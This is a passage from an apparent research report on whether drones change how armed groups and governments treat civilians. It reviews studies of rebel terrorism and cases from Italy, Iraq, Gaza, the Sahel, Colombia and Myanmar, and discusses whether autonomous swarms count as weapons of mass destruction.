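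Wood's 2010 result concerns how strong a group is, while other studies look at what rebels do just after a setback. Hultman (2007), using monthly data on rebel groups from 2002 to 2004, found that they killed more civilians when they were losing battles, and argued that they were looking for another way to hurt the government. Wood's *From Loss to Looting?* (2014) offers a different explanation, that rebels who have just lost men and supplies need to replace them quickly, and civilians are the nearest source. Wood tested this on the Lord's Resistance Army, which began in Uganda, and on a sample of African insurgencies since the Cold War. In both, heavy battlefield losses led to more attacks on civilians immediately afterwards, though the effect varied with how well a group controlled territory and how it funded itself.

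Drones could also have this effect on whichever side they hurt more. Rebels who lose their supply trucks to government drones may start robbing villages, even if they don't want to terrorise anyone and don't see robbery as a way to win the war.

Polo and González studied only terrorism, which they defined as attacks on noncombatants meant to influence an audience beyond the victims. They compared the share of a rebel group's fighters killed in battle each month with the group's terrorist attacks the following month, using data on about 150 groups in the Middle East, Asia and Africa between 1989 and 2009.

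Of the 159 groups that had suffered losses, 84 never used terrorism. Losses were followed by more terrorism only when the group had some reason to think that attacks would rally support, and Polo and González identified two such reasons. If the government had a record of indiscriminate repression, the rebels could hope to provoke a crackdown that would drive people to their side. If the rebels drew their support from one ethnic or religious group and the government did not, they could attack outsiders without killing their own supporters, and the reprisals would bind those supporters to them. In a 2004 letter to Osama bin Laden, for example, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, proposed attacking Iraq's Shia majority to provoke a harsh crackdown on the Sunni minority, who would then see al-Qaeda as their only protector.

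After very heavy losses, groups with exclusive ethnic or religious ties were 110 per cent more likely to use terrorism than groups without them. They also carried out 156 per cent more attacks and killed 261 per cent more people. The two kinds of group did not differ significantly when neither had suffered losses.

The estimates can also show what losses do to each kind of group. In the model for the number of attacks, losing a share *L* of its fighters in a month multiplies a group's expected attacks in the next month by

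- e^(−3.9*L*) if it has no exclusive ethnic or religious ties
- e^(2.2*L*) if it has them.

In this model, when a group loses a tenth of its fighters (*L* = 0.1), the number of attacks on civilians falls by about 32 per cent if the group has no such ties and rises by about 24 per cent if it does.

The results for repression follow the same pattern but are statistically weaker. After heavy losses, a group facing one of the most repressive governments was about three times as likely to use terrorism as a group facing one of the least repressive. Daily data on Islamic State from July to December 2015 also supported Polo and González's account that military pressure leads to terrorism in areas where Shia, Kurds and other outsiders live, rather than in purely Sunni areas. Looting is a poor explanation for this targeting, since a group short of supplies would rob whoever was closest.

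### Is terrorism a weapon of the weak?

*Is Terrorism Really a Weapon of the Weak?* (Fortna 2023) most directly challenges the idea that weakness leads to terrorism. It covers rebel organisations from 1970 to 2013 and counts only deliberately indiscriminate attacks on civilians, such as bombing a bus or a market. These should be the easiest attacks for a weak group, because they need less skill than killing a particular official or raiding a base.

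Fortna separately tested the main measures of a rebel group's weakness, including its strength relative to the government, popular support, control of territory, access to mountains or forests, and closeness to defeat. None had a consistent and statistically significant relationship with terrorism. In a summary of the study, *Is Terrorism a “Weapon of the Weak”?*, Fortna writes that groups on the verge of defeat may even be less likely to use terrorism than others. The Tamil Tigers, the only rebels in recent decades with both air and naval forces, were notorious for terrorism.

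A few findings weakly supported the conventional view. Groups at least as strong as their governments seemed to use terrorism less, but such groups are extremely rare. In ethnic conflicts, groups with less popular support killed more people through terrorism, but they were no more likely to start using it. For most rebels, then, moving from very weak to moderately weak should make little difference to their use of terrorism, and a few thousand drones would probably strengthen the Hill Front no more than that.

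A group's aims may matter more than its strength. *Extremism and Terrorism*, another study of rebels in civil wars, finds more terrorism among groups that want to change the state's ideology or overturn the distribution of power between identity groups. Groups that want to secede used no more terrorism than groups that want only autonomy. Drones are unlikely to change what a group wants. But if foreign patrons prefer to arm groups with radical aims, those groups may get more drones and commit more terrorism, and observers would wrongly blame the drones.

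### Italy, 1943 to 1945

The most detailed evidence about a strong army losing ground comes from the German retreat through Italy. Historians have documented the killing of nearly 10,000 civilians by German and Italian Fascist forces between 1943 and 1945. Costalli, Moro and Ruggeri (2019) used these records in *The Logic of Vulnerability and Civilian Victimization* to study whether the killing followed the movement of the front.

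The front stood still at the Gustav Line, south of Rome, until the Allies broke through in mid-1944. The Germans then retreated quickly to the Gothic Line, in the mountains between Florence and Bologna, where the front settled again between October and December. Costalli and colleagues divided the country into squares 25 kilometres wide and counted the civilians killed in each square each month. They compared the change in killings in the area the Germans retreated through with the change further north, which the front had not reached. This removes the effect of anything that affected both areas equally, such as Germany's worsening position in the war as a whole.

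The moving front added between 2.4 and 2.7 deaths per grid square per month, compared with an average of 0.63 for the whole country and period. When the front settled, killings fell by about 17 per square per month within 25 kilometres of the new line, and by 11 across a strip 75 kilometres deep. An analysis of one region, Emilia-Romagna, found the same pattern using smaller squares and weekly counts.

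The killing had been rising, but it fell through the autumn even as Germany's prospects got worse, which suggests that fear of defeat was not driving it. Costalli and colleagues attribute this pattern to the vulnerability of soldiers on the move. A retreating unit has no local informants and cannot tell partisans from villagers. Its supply lines are exposed, and it worries that civilians will report its position. On 13 June 1944, while other troops were withdrawing along the coast, a German battalion reached the village of Niccioleta in Tuscany. It found a few inhabitants standing guard with shotguns, mistook the village for a partisan stronghold and killed 83 people.

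An advancing army can be vulnerable in much the same way, and German troops also committed atrocities while advancing into the Soviet Union, so the explanation has more to do with movement than with losing. Retaliation appears to have been another cause besides vulnerability. In Emilia-Romagna, each soldier killed by partisans was associated with about five more civilian deaths in the same grid square and week. Costalli and colleagues accept that desperation may explain the killings of April 1945, when the German defence collapsed.

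If drones stop the front line from moving, as Schwartz and colleagues expect, this evidence suggests that soldiers near it will kill fewer civilians. Downes's findings suggest that a long, bloody stalemate leads to more violence against civilians. Both can be right, because they concern different kinds of violence. A stalemate may reduce killings by frightened troops, like those who shot villagers in Italy, but encourage governments to order blockades and bombing campaigns.

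However, drones make a static front less secure than it was in Italy, where a settled line gave the Germans safe supply roads and time to build networks of informants. FPV drones can attack trucks many kilometres behind the line, and a soldier who thinks a villager with a phone is guiding the drones may be as dangerous to civilians as the men who burst into Niccioleta.

### Why the results conflict

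The studies conflict partly because they count different things. Suppose the Hill Front shoots 30 villagers it suspects of informing. Wood's data would include the killings, but Fortna's would not, because Fortna excludes violence meant to control the population, which almost all rebel groups use. Now suppose the group bombs a café, killing ten people, and kills no other civilians that year. Fortna would count the attack, but it would fall below the Uppsala data's threshold of 25 deaths. Weak rebels may therefore coerce villagers more than strong rebels do without bombing public places more often.

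Most of these datasets also count deaths. If precise weapons shift attacks from people to power stations, as in Mykolaiv, they could show civilians becoming safer while a belligerent deliberately makes their lives unbearable.

Attacks on civilians can also cause the weakness or threat that seems to explain them. A government's massacres may create a major threat by driving people to join the rebels, and a group that uses terrorism may lose supporters and become weaker. Polo and González guard against this by comparing attacks with the previous month's losses, and Chae uses the previous year's military capacity. These time lags help, but rebels who see an offensive coming may start bombing before they have lost anyone. An offensive can also bring more fighting of every kind, which would increase both rebel losses and terrorist attacks even if the losses didn't cause the attacks.

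The Italian study deals with this problem best. Massacres in Tuscan villages did not cause the Gustav Line to collapse, so it is much more likely that the movement of the front led to the killing than the reverse. But the study covers only one army, with a particularly brutal record, in one country.

### What carries over to drones

The findings give different predictions for a war in which the weaker side gains drones.

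| Finding | What drones might change | Predicted effect on civilians |
|---|---|---|
| States attack civilians more in costly wars of attrition (Downes) | Assaults cost the stronger side more lives | More attacks by the stronger side |
| Governments kill more when guerrillas are a major threat (Valentino and colleagues) | The rebels become more dangerous | More attacks by the government |
| Guerrilla wars are worse for civilians than conventional ones (Balcells and Kalyvas) | The rebels can hold a front | Fewer attacks |
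| Armies kill more when the front moves (Costalli and colleagues) | The front freezes | Fewer killings near it, if supply roads are safe |
| Capable rebels kill fewer civilians (Wood) | The rebels become stronger | Fewer attacks by rebels who need local support |
| Some rebels turn to terrorism after heavy losses (Polo and González) | Rebel losses fall, then rise as the government adapts | Less terrorism at first and more later, from some groups |

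The predictions for the stronger side deserve the most weight where drones inflict very heavy losses on its attacking forces and the civilians cannot punish it politically. Attrition is a better guide here than military capacity, because drones directly increase the losses from an assault but leave an army's budget and size mostly unchanged. But a government that calls off its assaults may never become desperate in Downes's sense.

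The evidence gives only modest support to the hope that weaker belligerents will use drones instead of terrorism. Wood's results favour it, Fortna's give it little support, and Polo and González's suggest that it depends on the group and on how the government behaves. Polo and González's data give more support to the idea that the weaker side turns to terrorism out of desperation, but only for groups that expect terrorism to win them support. If a government develops good countermeasures and begins killing rebels in large numbers, it should expect more bombings from a sectarian group, and perhaps fewer from one that recruits across the whole population.

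Research on weapons has so far focused more on who wins than on how civilians fare. *Weapons of the weak* (2025) measures the firepower of guerrillas' small arms in counterinsurgency campaigns from 1800 to 2005. It finds that deadlier firearms made hit-and-run attacks more effective and improved insurgents' chances of success. This is good historical evidence that cheap weapons can narrow the gap between weak and strong. Combining such data with records of attacks on civilians would test whether narrowing that gap changes how often civilians are attacked, at least for rifles. A similar study of drones would need to follow the same belligerents before and after the drones arrived, and to record whether a pilot or software guided each one.

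## What have armed groups done with drones against soldiers and civilians?

In 2016 and 2017 the Islamic State ran the first large drone-bombing campaign by an armed group, in Iraq and Syria. It had a new weapon that worked against soldiers, it was willing to kill civilians, and it was losing the war, so its record is relevant to all three versions of the argument that concern the weaker side: substitution, opportunity and desperation.

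### The Islamic State in Iraq and Syria

*The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) describes the group's bureaucratic drone programme. Pilots in two Iraqi provinces filled in the same four-page form, which had checklists for before and after each flight and tick boxes for the type of mission, including "bombing". Buyers obtained drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, partly through firms that two Bangladeshi brothers ran in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. Workshops altered ordinary camera drones to drop small grenades. A person flew each drone, with little more software than a hobbyist would have.

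The Islamic State's drones first killed in October 2016, when one blew up while two Kurdish soldiers were examining it. By the spring of 2017, the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone attacks a month. Brown, Askonas and Allen (2020), in *How the Army Out-Innovated the Islamic State's Drones*, estimate that drones damaged at least 56 Iraqi military vehicles and killed or wounded more than 100 soldiers. The group also used drones to guide suicide drivers through the streets of Mosul and to help mortar crews correct their aim. An American general recalled a day in early 2017 when about 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance almost stopped.

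Drone attacks also hurt residents of Mosul. In February 2017 a surgeon there estimated that the attacks were sending at least ten patients a day to one hospital. At that rate, the hospital would receive about 300 patients in a month, well above the number of confirmed military casualties for the whole campaign. But the estimate does not separate civilians from soldiers, and nobody appears to have worked out what share of the group's drone attacks targeted each.

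There is little sign that the Islamic State's other attacks on civilians became rarer, as they should have if drones had replaced them. In January 2017, during the battle for Mosul, an Islamic State truck bomb killed at least 35 people in a Shia district of Baghdad. The UN human rights office counted at least 2,521 civilian deaths in the Mosul battle and attributed most of them to the Islamic State, including 741 executions. Military officials whom Rassler cites believed that the group's drone bombs had killed a little over a dozen people in all. Approaching defeat may have made the group more murderous, but it had also massacred civilians in 2014, when it was winning.

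Government forces took about a year to bring Islamic State's drones under control. At first, Iraqi soldiers could only shoot at them with rifles. American troops were better prepared because a small army unit had started flying mock attack drones against them in exercises in 2008. From May 2015, the unit trained more than 200 soldiers a week in Kuwait to spot and defeat small drones. Its advisers later connected radars, jammers and guns into layered defences, while other American forces hunted the people who built and flew the drones. Brown and colleagues report that the group's drones had not directly killed any American soldier by the end of 2020.

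In September 2017, American-backed forces reported only seven sightings of Islamic State drones. Hennigan (2017), in *Islamic State's Drone Operation Faltering, But U.S. Commanders See Broader Danger Ahead*, attributes the decline to American air strikes in eastern Syria. The loss of Mosul and its workshops must also have contributed. The drones had slowed a much stronger coalition for some months, but they never came close to cancelling its conventional advantage.

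### What the targets were up to 2023

*Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt 2024), the best count across many groups, records 1,122 armed drone attacks by non-state groups between 2006 and 2023. Of these, 50.5 per cent were on military targets. Another 24.6 per cent had no known target, mostly because the drones were shot down on the way. Excluding those, the military share is 67 per cent.

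Among known targets, the military share was about 69 per cent in an earlier version of the dataset, published in 2020, which is hardly different from the share in the later version. The military share of all targets fell from 57 per cent, but largely because more targets are unknown in the later version, so the fall is little evidence that armed groups were turning away from soldiers.

The Houthis carried out 431 of the attacks (38 per cent), more than any other group. They made all the attacks on merchant ships, 88 per cent of those on civilian airports and most of those on energy sites. Haugstvedt therefore treats them as an outlier that is more willing to hit civilian targets. This is right about infrastructure, but less so about people. The Houthis made only 28 per cent of the attacks on private citizens and their property, so these targets made up a somewhat larger share of other groups'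 attacks than of the Houthis'.

Few of the attacks killed many people. The attacks for which Haugstvedt could find a death toll killed an average of 0.79 people each. Two attacks on military sites in Yemen and Syria, which also involved missiles, killed at least 200 of the 494 people who died. Without those two, the average falls below 0.5.

These figures probably make armed groups look somewhat more discriminating than they are. Groups like to publish videos of drones hitting tanks, but have less reason to publish one of a drone hitting a house. The count also stops just before attacks on civilians may have increased. Greenwood (2026), who has been collecting cases worldwide, writes in *What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?* that attacks on civilians with small, cheap drones have become far more common since early 2024. But states carry out many of those attacks, and Greenwood's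 examples come largely from Russia's war in Ukraine.

### 7 October 2023

A drone attack on a military target can be the first step in an attack on civilians. On the morning of 7 October 2023, under cover of thousands of rockets, Hamas flew small drones to Gaza's border fence and dropped explosives on Israeli cameras, communications masts and remote-controlled guns. Soldiers watching the border on screens lost much of their view, and gunmen broke through the fence in dozens of places. They overran army bases, went from house to house in nearby villages and attacked a music festival. According to a count cited by Human Rights Watch, 815 of the 1,195 people they killed were civilians. They also took 251 people hostage.

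A dataset like Haugstvedt's would correctly record the strikes on the cameras and guns as attacks on military targets. So the share of drone attacks aimed at military targets can be high even when a group uses its drones to make a massacre possible.

No major fighting was under way that morning, so Hamas was not losing a conventional war. It was arguably desperate in a looser sense, since it had lived under an Israeli and Egyptian blockade for 16 years and may have felt that time was against it. The opportunity mechanism fits the events better, because a cheap way to disable border surveillance gave Hamas access to people it had long been willing to kill. The attack is also poor evidence for substitution, because the attackers were defeating soldiers and killing civilians within the same few hours. Human pilots flew the drones. Israel's force was the more automated one, and its reliance on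 remote sensors and guns gave Hamas useful targets.

Israel's campaign in Gaza then killed far more civilians than the attack had. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 Palestinian deaths by the ceasefire of October 2025, without separating fighters from civilians. The UN human rights office verified 8,119 deaths from the first six months of the war, about 70 per cent of them women and children. UN-backed monitors confirmed a famine in and around Gaza City in August 2025. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, nearly all Palestinian civilians were directly exposed to violence that year. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide. Israel rejects this conclusion and says it attacks Hamas, which fights from among civilians.

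Israel's military has said that it uses software called the Gospel to help produce targets quickly, so the stronger side in this war had most of the AI. It is hard to say how many of the deaths were due to the software, because commanders also decided how many bystanders they were prepared to kill for each target.

The campaign suggests a route from drones to civilian deaths that the three-link argument leaves out. A weaker belligerent can use cheap drones to carry out an atrocity, and the stronger one may respond to it with enormous force, without a stalemate in between. This differs from the strong-side desperation that the argument describes, because Israel lost sight of its border for some hours but never lost its conventional advantage.

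### The Sahel and Congo

Insurgents in Africa have mostly used drones against soldiers. ADF Magazine, which the American military's Africa Command publishes, reports nearly 60 drone attacks by armed groups on the continent in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024. Al-Qaeda's affiliate JNIM and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist movement in northern Mali, carried out more than half of the 2025 attacks.

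The attacks that reporters have described in detail fit this pattern. In December 2024 the Islamic State's West African branch sent four drones with improvised grenades against military positions in north-east Nigeria, according to Lawfare. *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) describes four simultaneous attacks by the same group on Nigerian forces in October 2025 that relied heavily on drones. In April 2026 JNIM and the FLA launched a joint offensive against Mali's army and its Russian allies. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis et al., 2026) describes videos of FPV drones hitting a Russian vehicle and three men at an airfield. *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (Noude, 2026) reports that JNIM used drones to open an ambush on 28 September that killed at least four Russians.

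Jihadist groups in the Sahel are an exception. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, reports that they have used drones to drop explosives on both civilian and military targets, but it gives no proportions.

These groups' other attacks weaken this apparent support for the substitution mechanism. allAfrica's *Mounting Fatalities Linked to Militant Islamist Violence in Africa Amid Shifting Tactics* (2026) reports a record 23,872 deaths linked to Islamist groups in Africa over a year, including soldiers and militants. Even if each of the 60 or so drone attacks in 2025 had killed ten people, those deaths would make up less than 3 per cent of such a total. JNIM also began attacking fuel convoys bound for Mali's capital in September 2025, when it was gaining ground and its drones were working, and the resulting shortages hurt the whole city.

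M23, a Rwandan-backed rebel group in eastern Congo, had a fairly clear military reason for its best-known drone attack. Congo's army bought Chinese attack drones in 2023 and added Turkish ones in 2024. According to HORN's *Military Technological Evolution*, the drones hurt M23 enough that in April 2025 it offered to leave the town of Walikale if the army withdrew them. In February 2026 M23 sent at least eight one-way attack drones against Kisangani's international airport, the army's main air base for the war. Defenders stopped several of them.

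The attack endangered civilians, who also use the airport, but it is weak evidence of civilian victimisation because the army uses the airport too. There is much stronger evidence in the UN human rights office's report that M23 fighters killed at least 319 civilians, mostly farmers, in four villages in July 2025. M23 denied it. If the report is right, the group that hit the army's air base was already killing large numbers of civilians by much simpler means.

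### Colombia and Mexico

Drone attacks by Colombian armed groups increased from one in 2023 to 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to ACLED figures reported by The Guardian (2026). The defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333 in the same years. By 2025 almost all the major groups had armed drones. Most of the attacks targeted police, army patrols and rival groups, but neither count comes with a published percentage. Some attacks have killed civilians. In July 2024 an explosive from a drone killed a ten-year-old boy at a football pitch in the town of El Plateado.

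Many cartel drone attacks have been recorded in Mexico, but there is very little information about their targets. Kempkey and colleagues count five attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, for a total of 605. Haugstvedt could verify the date, place and target of only 22 up to the end of 2023, and most of those were against other cartels, soldiers or police. People in parts of Michoacán and Guerrero have fled their villages after drone attacks, so the share of attacks aimed at civilians could be much higher than in the verified cases.

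Cartels are not trying to win a war, so arguments about winning and losing are hard to test on them. They are useful mainly as evidence that an armed group can adopt drones quickly without a foreign patron, a political cause or, as far as is known, much AI.

### Why some groups also attack civilians

| Group | Main known drone targets | Needed the support of the civilians it attacked? | Fortunes at the time |
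|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, 2016–17 | Soldiers and vehicles, and some people in Mosul | No, many lived in districts it had lost | Losing |
| Houthis | Soldiers, ships, airports, energy sites | No, many were foreigners | Holding their ground |
| Hamas, 7 October | Border defences, before a massacre | No | No major fighting |
| JNIM and the FLA | Soldiers and Russian forces | Often, in the countryside | Gaining |
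| Colombian groups | Police, soldiers and rivals | Partly | Mixed |

Whether a group was losing is a poor explanation for its choice of targets. The Islamic State was the only group in the table that was clearly losing, and it used its drones mainly against soldiers. The Houthis were not losing when they attacked merchant ships, and Hamas chose when to attack.

Ideology is only a slightly better explanation of how groups use drones. JNIM and the Islamic State are both jihadist movements and both used drones mainly in battle, although the Islamic State has been much more willing to massacre people of other faiths. ICCT's *A Comparative Study of Non-State Violent Drone use in the Middle East* looked at the Islamic State, Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and the Kurdistan Workers' Party, and found that each group fitted drones into its existing strategy rather than following a common path. On that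 view, ideology affects whom a group wants to hurt, and the group uses its drones accordingly.

The cases best fit the view that armed groups attack civilians less when they depend on local people, which agrees with Wood's and Zhukov's work on violence against civilians. The Houthis and Hamas mainly attacked people whose hostility did them little harm. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, which have outside backing, have bombed camps for displaced people, while Myanmar's resistance, which relies on villagers, has mostly attacked the junta's forces. BISI's *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups* notes that insurgents also use drones to impress local people and gain legitimacy. But JNIM needs the goodwill of many Malians and cut off their fuel anyway, so dependence is at best a partial restraint.

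The range of a group's drones may explain as much as any of these factors. A quadcopter carrying a grenade flies only a few kilometres, and the enemies that close to a fighter are usually soldiers. The Houthis had Iranian-designed drones that could reach airports and refineries in other countries, so they had many more targets to choose from. If this is right, JNIM's good record with drones may partly reflect their short range, and could worsen as the group gets longer-range ones.

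Longer range also makes it easier to escape blame. Just Security's *Drones Are Changing How Wars Harm Civilians* points out that a force can fly drones into an area where it has no fighters. Twenty years ago, an investigator could be confident that a drone strike in Somalia was American, but several states and at least two armed groups now fly drones there. Victims who don't know who sent a drone can't easily punish the attacker, which makes the opportunity mechanism more likely to operate.

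None of these comparisons shows whether drones made any group treat civilians better or worse overall. To find out, we would need each group's total attacks on civilians, by every method, before and after it got drones. ACLED recorded more than 56,000 incidents of violence against civilians worldwide in 2025, the most in five years, and attributed about two-thirds to armed groups and mobs, but most of that violence was unrelated to drones.

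### Are swarms weapons of mass destruction?

People either flew the drones described so far or sent them to a fixed place. The worry about AI is that drone swarms able to choose their own targets would let a few people kill a great many. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* draws on the analyst Zachary Kallenborn to argue that there is a strong case for classing "armed fully autonomous drone swarms" as weapons of mass destruction. The usual definition, which a UN commission adopted in 1948, covers atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect, so it could include such swarms.

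The case for including swarms rests on scale and control. A massacre with rifles needs many willing killers, and one with hand-flown drones needs many pilots, but an autonomous swarm would need very few people. If the software could not reliably tell a fighter from a bystander, nobody would really be deciding whom the swarm killed, and states have been most willing to outlaw weapons that kill indiscriminately.

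In Haugstvedt's data, 79 per cent of attacks used a single drone. The largest used 17, and the defenders reportedly shot down all of them. ICCT found no evidence that any armed group had seriously tried to deliver chemical, biological or nuclear weapons by drone. The Islamic State worked on chemical weapons and drones at the same time, but apparently never tried to combine them. ICCT has also criticised much of the older writing on terrorist drones for speculating about scenarios instead of examining how groups actually develop and use them. These points are a fair objection to treating swarms as a present danger, but they do little to weaken the argument about what swarms would be if they existed.

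A better objection is that the harm depends on the number of drones. A small drone usually kills nobody or a handful of people, so a swarm of fifty would be closer to a large truck bomb than to a nuclear weapon, which can destroy a city. The comparison becomes reasonable at some size, but it is hard to say what size. If an army used a swarm to destroy a column of tanks with no civilians nearby, it would also be odd to call that mass destruction, since artillery could do the same. Stretching the term might even do harm, if it made chemical and biological weapons seem less exceptional.

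What a swarm is called matters less for escalation than for arms control. A swarm attack on a crowd would count as unconventional escalation because of who was attacked, whatever the label. The label would matter for escalation only if states came to treat autonomous swarms like poison gas, which is a crime to use even against soldiers, and they have not yet done so.

Such software would be dangerous in practice because it would remove a limit on the groups most willing to kill civilians. The Islamic State had to find, train and replace its pilots, and American forces weakened the programme partly by killing them. ISS Africa's *Drones as weapons* finds that the drones a group acquires seem to depend on its outside support, the territory it holds and its members' technical skill. Autonomy would reduce the need for skilled pilots, but a group would still have to acquire and store hundreds of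 drones, so the first armed group with a real swarm will probably have a state's backing.

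## How have governments fought rebels who gained drones, and rebels who did not?

Three current civil wars help test strong-side desperation, the claim that an army turns on civilians once rebels' drones have taken away its conventional advantage. Myanmar is closest to the invented war in Varda, because resistance groups with cheap drones helped inflict the army's worst defeats since it first seized power in 1962. In Sudan, only the army had aircraft at first, but the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) fighting it later obtained attack drones from abroad. In Ethiopia, the government has kept a large lead in drones over the Tigrayan and Amhara forces fighting it. If losing their advantage makes armies attack civilians, Myanmar's army should have become much more violent after its defeats, and Ethiopia's should have been comparatively restrained.

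These wars are poor evidence about AI, since people fly nearly all the drones. In Myanmar, jammers regularly bring down resistance drones, so few of those drones can have terminal guidance. Some of the Myanmar military's newer drones hover until a target appears, which a pilot watching the video can also make a drone do without AI.

### How Myanmar's resistance built an air force

After the coup of February 2021, Myanmar's military killed hundreds of protesters. New armed groups formed and allied with ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades. They faced about 350,000 soldiers with jets and artillery, and many of the new fighters had no rifles. Arnold (2026), in *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*, describes how the new groups began with fertiliser bombs and were attacking from the air within months. They bought Chinese farm drones and small camera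 drones online, smuggled them in from China and Thailand, and reassembled them using 3D printers. Many learned how from videos.

ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) dates the first resistance drone attack to December 2021 and counts more than 2,100 by July 2025. A farm drone, which cost about $3,000 in 2023, could drop mortar rounds on fortified hilltops that fighters with rifles and homemade mines had little hope of taking.

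On 27 October 2023 three ethnic armies launched Operation 1027, an offensive in northern Shan State, on the Chinese border. They had been buying drones in bulk for months. Arnold reports that they probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs on army positions during the operation, often from many drones at once, whereas earlier attacks had mostly been isolated strikes. The bombing wore down garrisons and broke up counter-attacks, so infantry could surround and overrun the bases. Resistance groups elsewhere then launched their own offensives. By the end of 2024 they had taken over 40 per cent of the country.

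Besides drones, Arnold credits three years of losses that had exhausted the army, good coordination between the three ethnic armies, and the artillery they captured along the way. The army still kept some of its conventional advantage. Few resistance groups could shoot down a jet, so the army could still bomb the dozens of towns it had lost.

### Did attacks on civilians rise after the defeats?

The table shows the course of the war alongside ACLED's count of military air strikes and the civilian deaths reported by UN Myanmar, the UN's office in the country.

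| Year | The war on the ground | Air strikes, January to May | Civilian deaths, whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The army gives up rural areas, then loses much of northern Shan from late October | 197 | 1,639 |
| 2024 | The army loses nearly 100 towns by August | 640 | At least 1,824 |
| 2025 | The army counter-attacks and retakes some towns | 1,134 | Sources disagree |

The timing of the air strikes fits strong-side desperation well. The strikes more than tripled between the early months of 2023 and the same months of 2024, and the army suffered major defeats between those two periods. UN Myanmar links the strikes to the military's decline, describing "retaliatory airstrikes and artillery shelling" on civilians while the military's grip on power was eroding. OHCHR's *Update on the Human Rights Situation in Myanmar* (2025), from the UN human rights office, likewise says that the military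 increased its violence as it lost extensive territory.

Civilian deaths rose much less than air strikes did, by about 11 per cent. And the harm to civilians was growing quickly long before Operation 1027. According to Explosive Weapons Monitor's *The use and impact of explosive weapons in Myanmar*, incidents in which explosive weapons harmed civilians more than doubled in 2021, almost doubled again in 2022 and rose by 60 per cent in 2023. If we set 2020 at 100, that makes more than 200 in 2021, about 400 in 2022 and about 640 in 2023. The number for 2024 had passed the 2023 total by August, a pace at least 50 per cent higher than the year before. That looks more like the old trend continuing than a sudden break. (The military was responsible for 70 per cent of these incidents between the coup and August 2024, so the trend is mostly but not entirely its doing.)

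The figures are easier to reconcile if the defeats changed how the army attacked civilians more than how many it killed. Soldiers can't raid a village they can no longer reach, but jets can still bomb it. ACLED's count also covers strikes on every kind of target, and an army that has lost a hundred towns has many more enemy positions to bomb. Still, Arnold is probably right that losing ground made things worse for civilians. Arnold writes that the military had long terrorised civilians as a matter of doctrine, and that after Operation 1027 it intensified these methods to unprecedented levels, burning villages as well as bombing them.

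The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's *Government of Myanmar (Burma)* describes a strategy called "four cuts", which the army has used since the mid-1960s to deprive insurgents of food, money, intelligence and recruits. Troops ordered villagers to move to places under military control and treated anyone who stayed behind as an insurgent. In 2017, after militants attacked about 30 police posts and killed at least a dozen members of the security forces, the army and Buddhist militants drove some 650,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country. The militants who attacked the police posts had no drones, and the army was in no danger of losing to them.

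Myanmar's army seems to launch air strikes in response to fighting in general, not only to its own losses. DVB's *Changing Conflict Dynamics in Myanmar* (2026), an analysis of ACLED data by a Burmese news organisation, finds the most air strikes in Sagaing, followed by Rakhine and Shan. The army suffered some of its worst defeats in Rakhine and Shan, but Sagaing, in the centre of the country, has been the most persistent area of ground fighting since 2022.

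### The army recovers but keeps bombing

The defeats also led the military to seek a conventional remedy. The junta's leader visited Chinese drone makers in November 2023. The military began conscription in February 2024, bought an initial 2,000 to 3,000 farm drones that summer and set up a drone directorate in July, with Chinese and Russian help. It put new jammers in almost all its major bases. China restricted exports of drones and parts at the junta's request, and the price of a farm drone in Myanmar roughly doubled, to $6,250. By mid-2025 the army had the initiative in drone warfare and was retaking towns, though it had recovered little of the countryside. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) attributes 40 of 55 recent drone strikes to the junta and 12 to the new resistance groups.

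An army that is losing its advantage can therefore adapt and escalate at the same time. The threat of defeat gave the generals a reason to do both, and some of the equipment they bought was useful for both.

DVB finds that air strikes reached their highest level in 2025, while ground clashes levelled off. If defeat had been the main cause of the bombing, the bombing should have eased as the army recovered. After an earthquake in March 2025, several armed groups declared temporary ceasefires so that aid could get through. Clashes fell, but the monthly number of air strikes peaked shortly afterwards. The opportunity mechanism explains this better than desperation does, because the army bombed most heavily when its enemies were pressing it least.

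Cheap aircraft made the bombing easier to sustain. Jets need trained crews and foreign currency for fuel. Since December 2024 the military has also dropped bombs from paramotors, powered paragliders that carry up to three soldiers. ACLED recorded two paramotor incidents in 2024 and 353 in 2025 (The Guardian, 2026). The military uses them mainly where its opponents lack the weapons to shoot them down. Paramotors, which need no software, are another low-cost technology that spread to the stronger side.

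The military's drones have also killed mostly civilians in the strikes that ACLED counts outside ground battles. More than 570 such strikes killed at least 191 people, of whom at least 158 (83 per cent) were civilians. The share across all strikes must be lower, because ACLED records strikes during active fighting as part of the battle, and those are the most likely to kill fighters. The resistance's drones have harmed civilians too, sometimes by accident. In November 2023 a military jammer brought down an armed resistance drone, which crashed into a monastery and injured a young monk.

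It is unclear whether more civilians died in Myanmar in 2025 than in 2024. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Myanmar 2025* calls 2025 the deadliest year for civilians since the coup. UCDP's *Myanmar (Burma)* reports that deliberate killing of civilians declined, but cautions that thin media coverage may explain part of the fall in recorded deaths. The UN verified at least 702 civilian deaths between August 2025 and January 2026, 476 of them from air strikes, according to UN Geneva (2026). That is 117 a month, down from 152 a month in 2024, but the share killed from the air rose from 35 to 68 per cent.

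The military was trying to regain ground during those six months. Newswav's *UN blames Myanmar's military for over 700 civilian deaths during election period* reports that civilian deaths surged in August and September and again in December, as the army tried to consolidate its control around an election. A defender of strong-side desperation could answer that the army still controlled much less of the country than before the war and may have felt desperate throughout. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test, because almost any government facing a serious rebellion would then count as desperate. The military has said in the past that it attacks only legitimate targets.

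### Sudan, where both sides got drones

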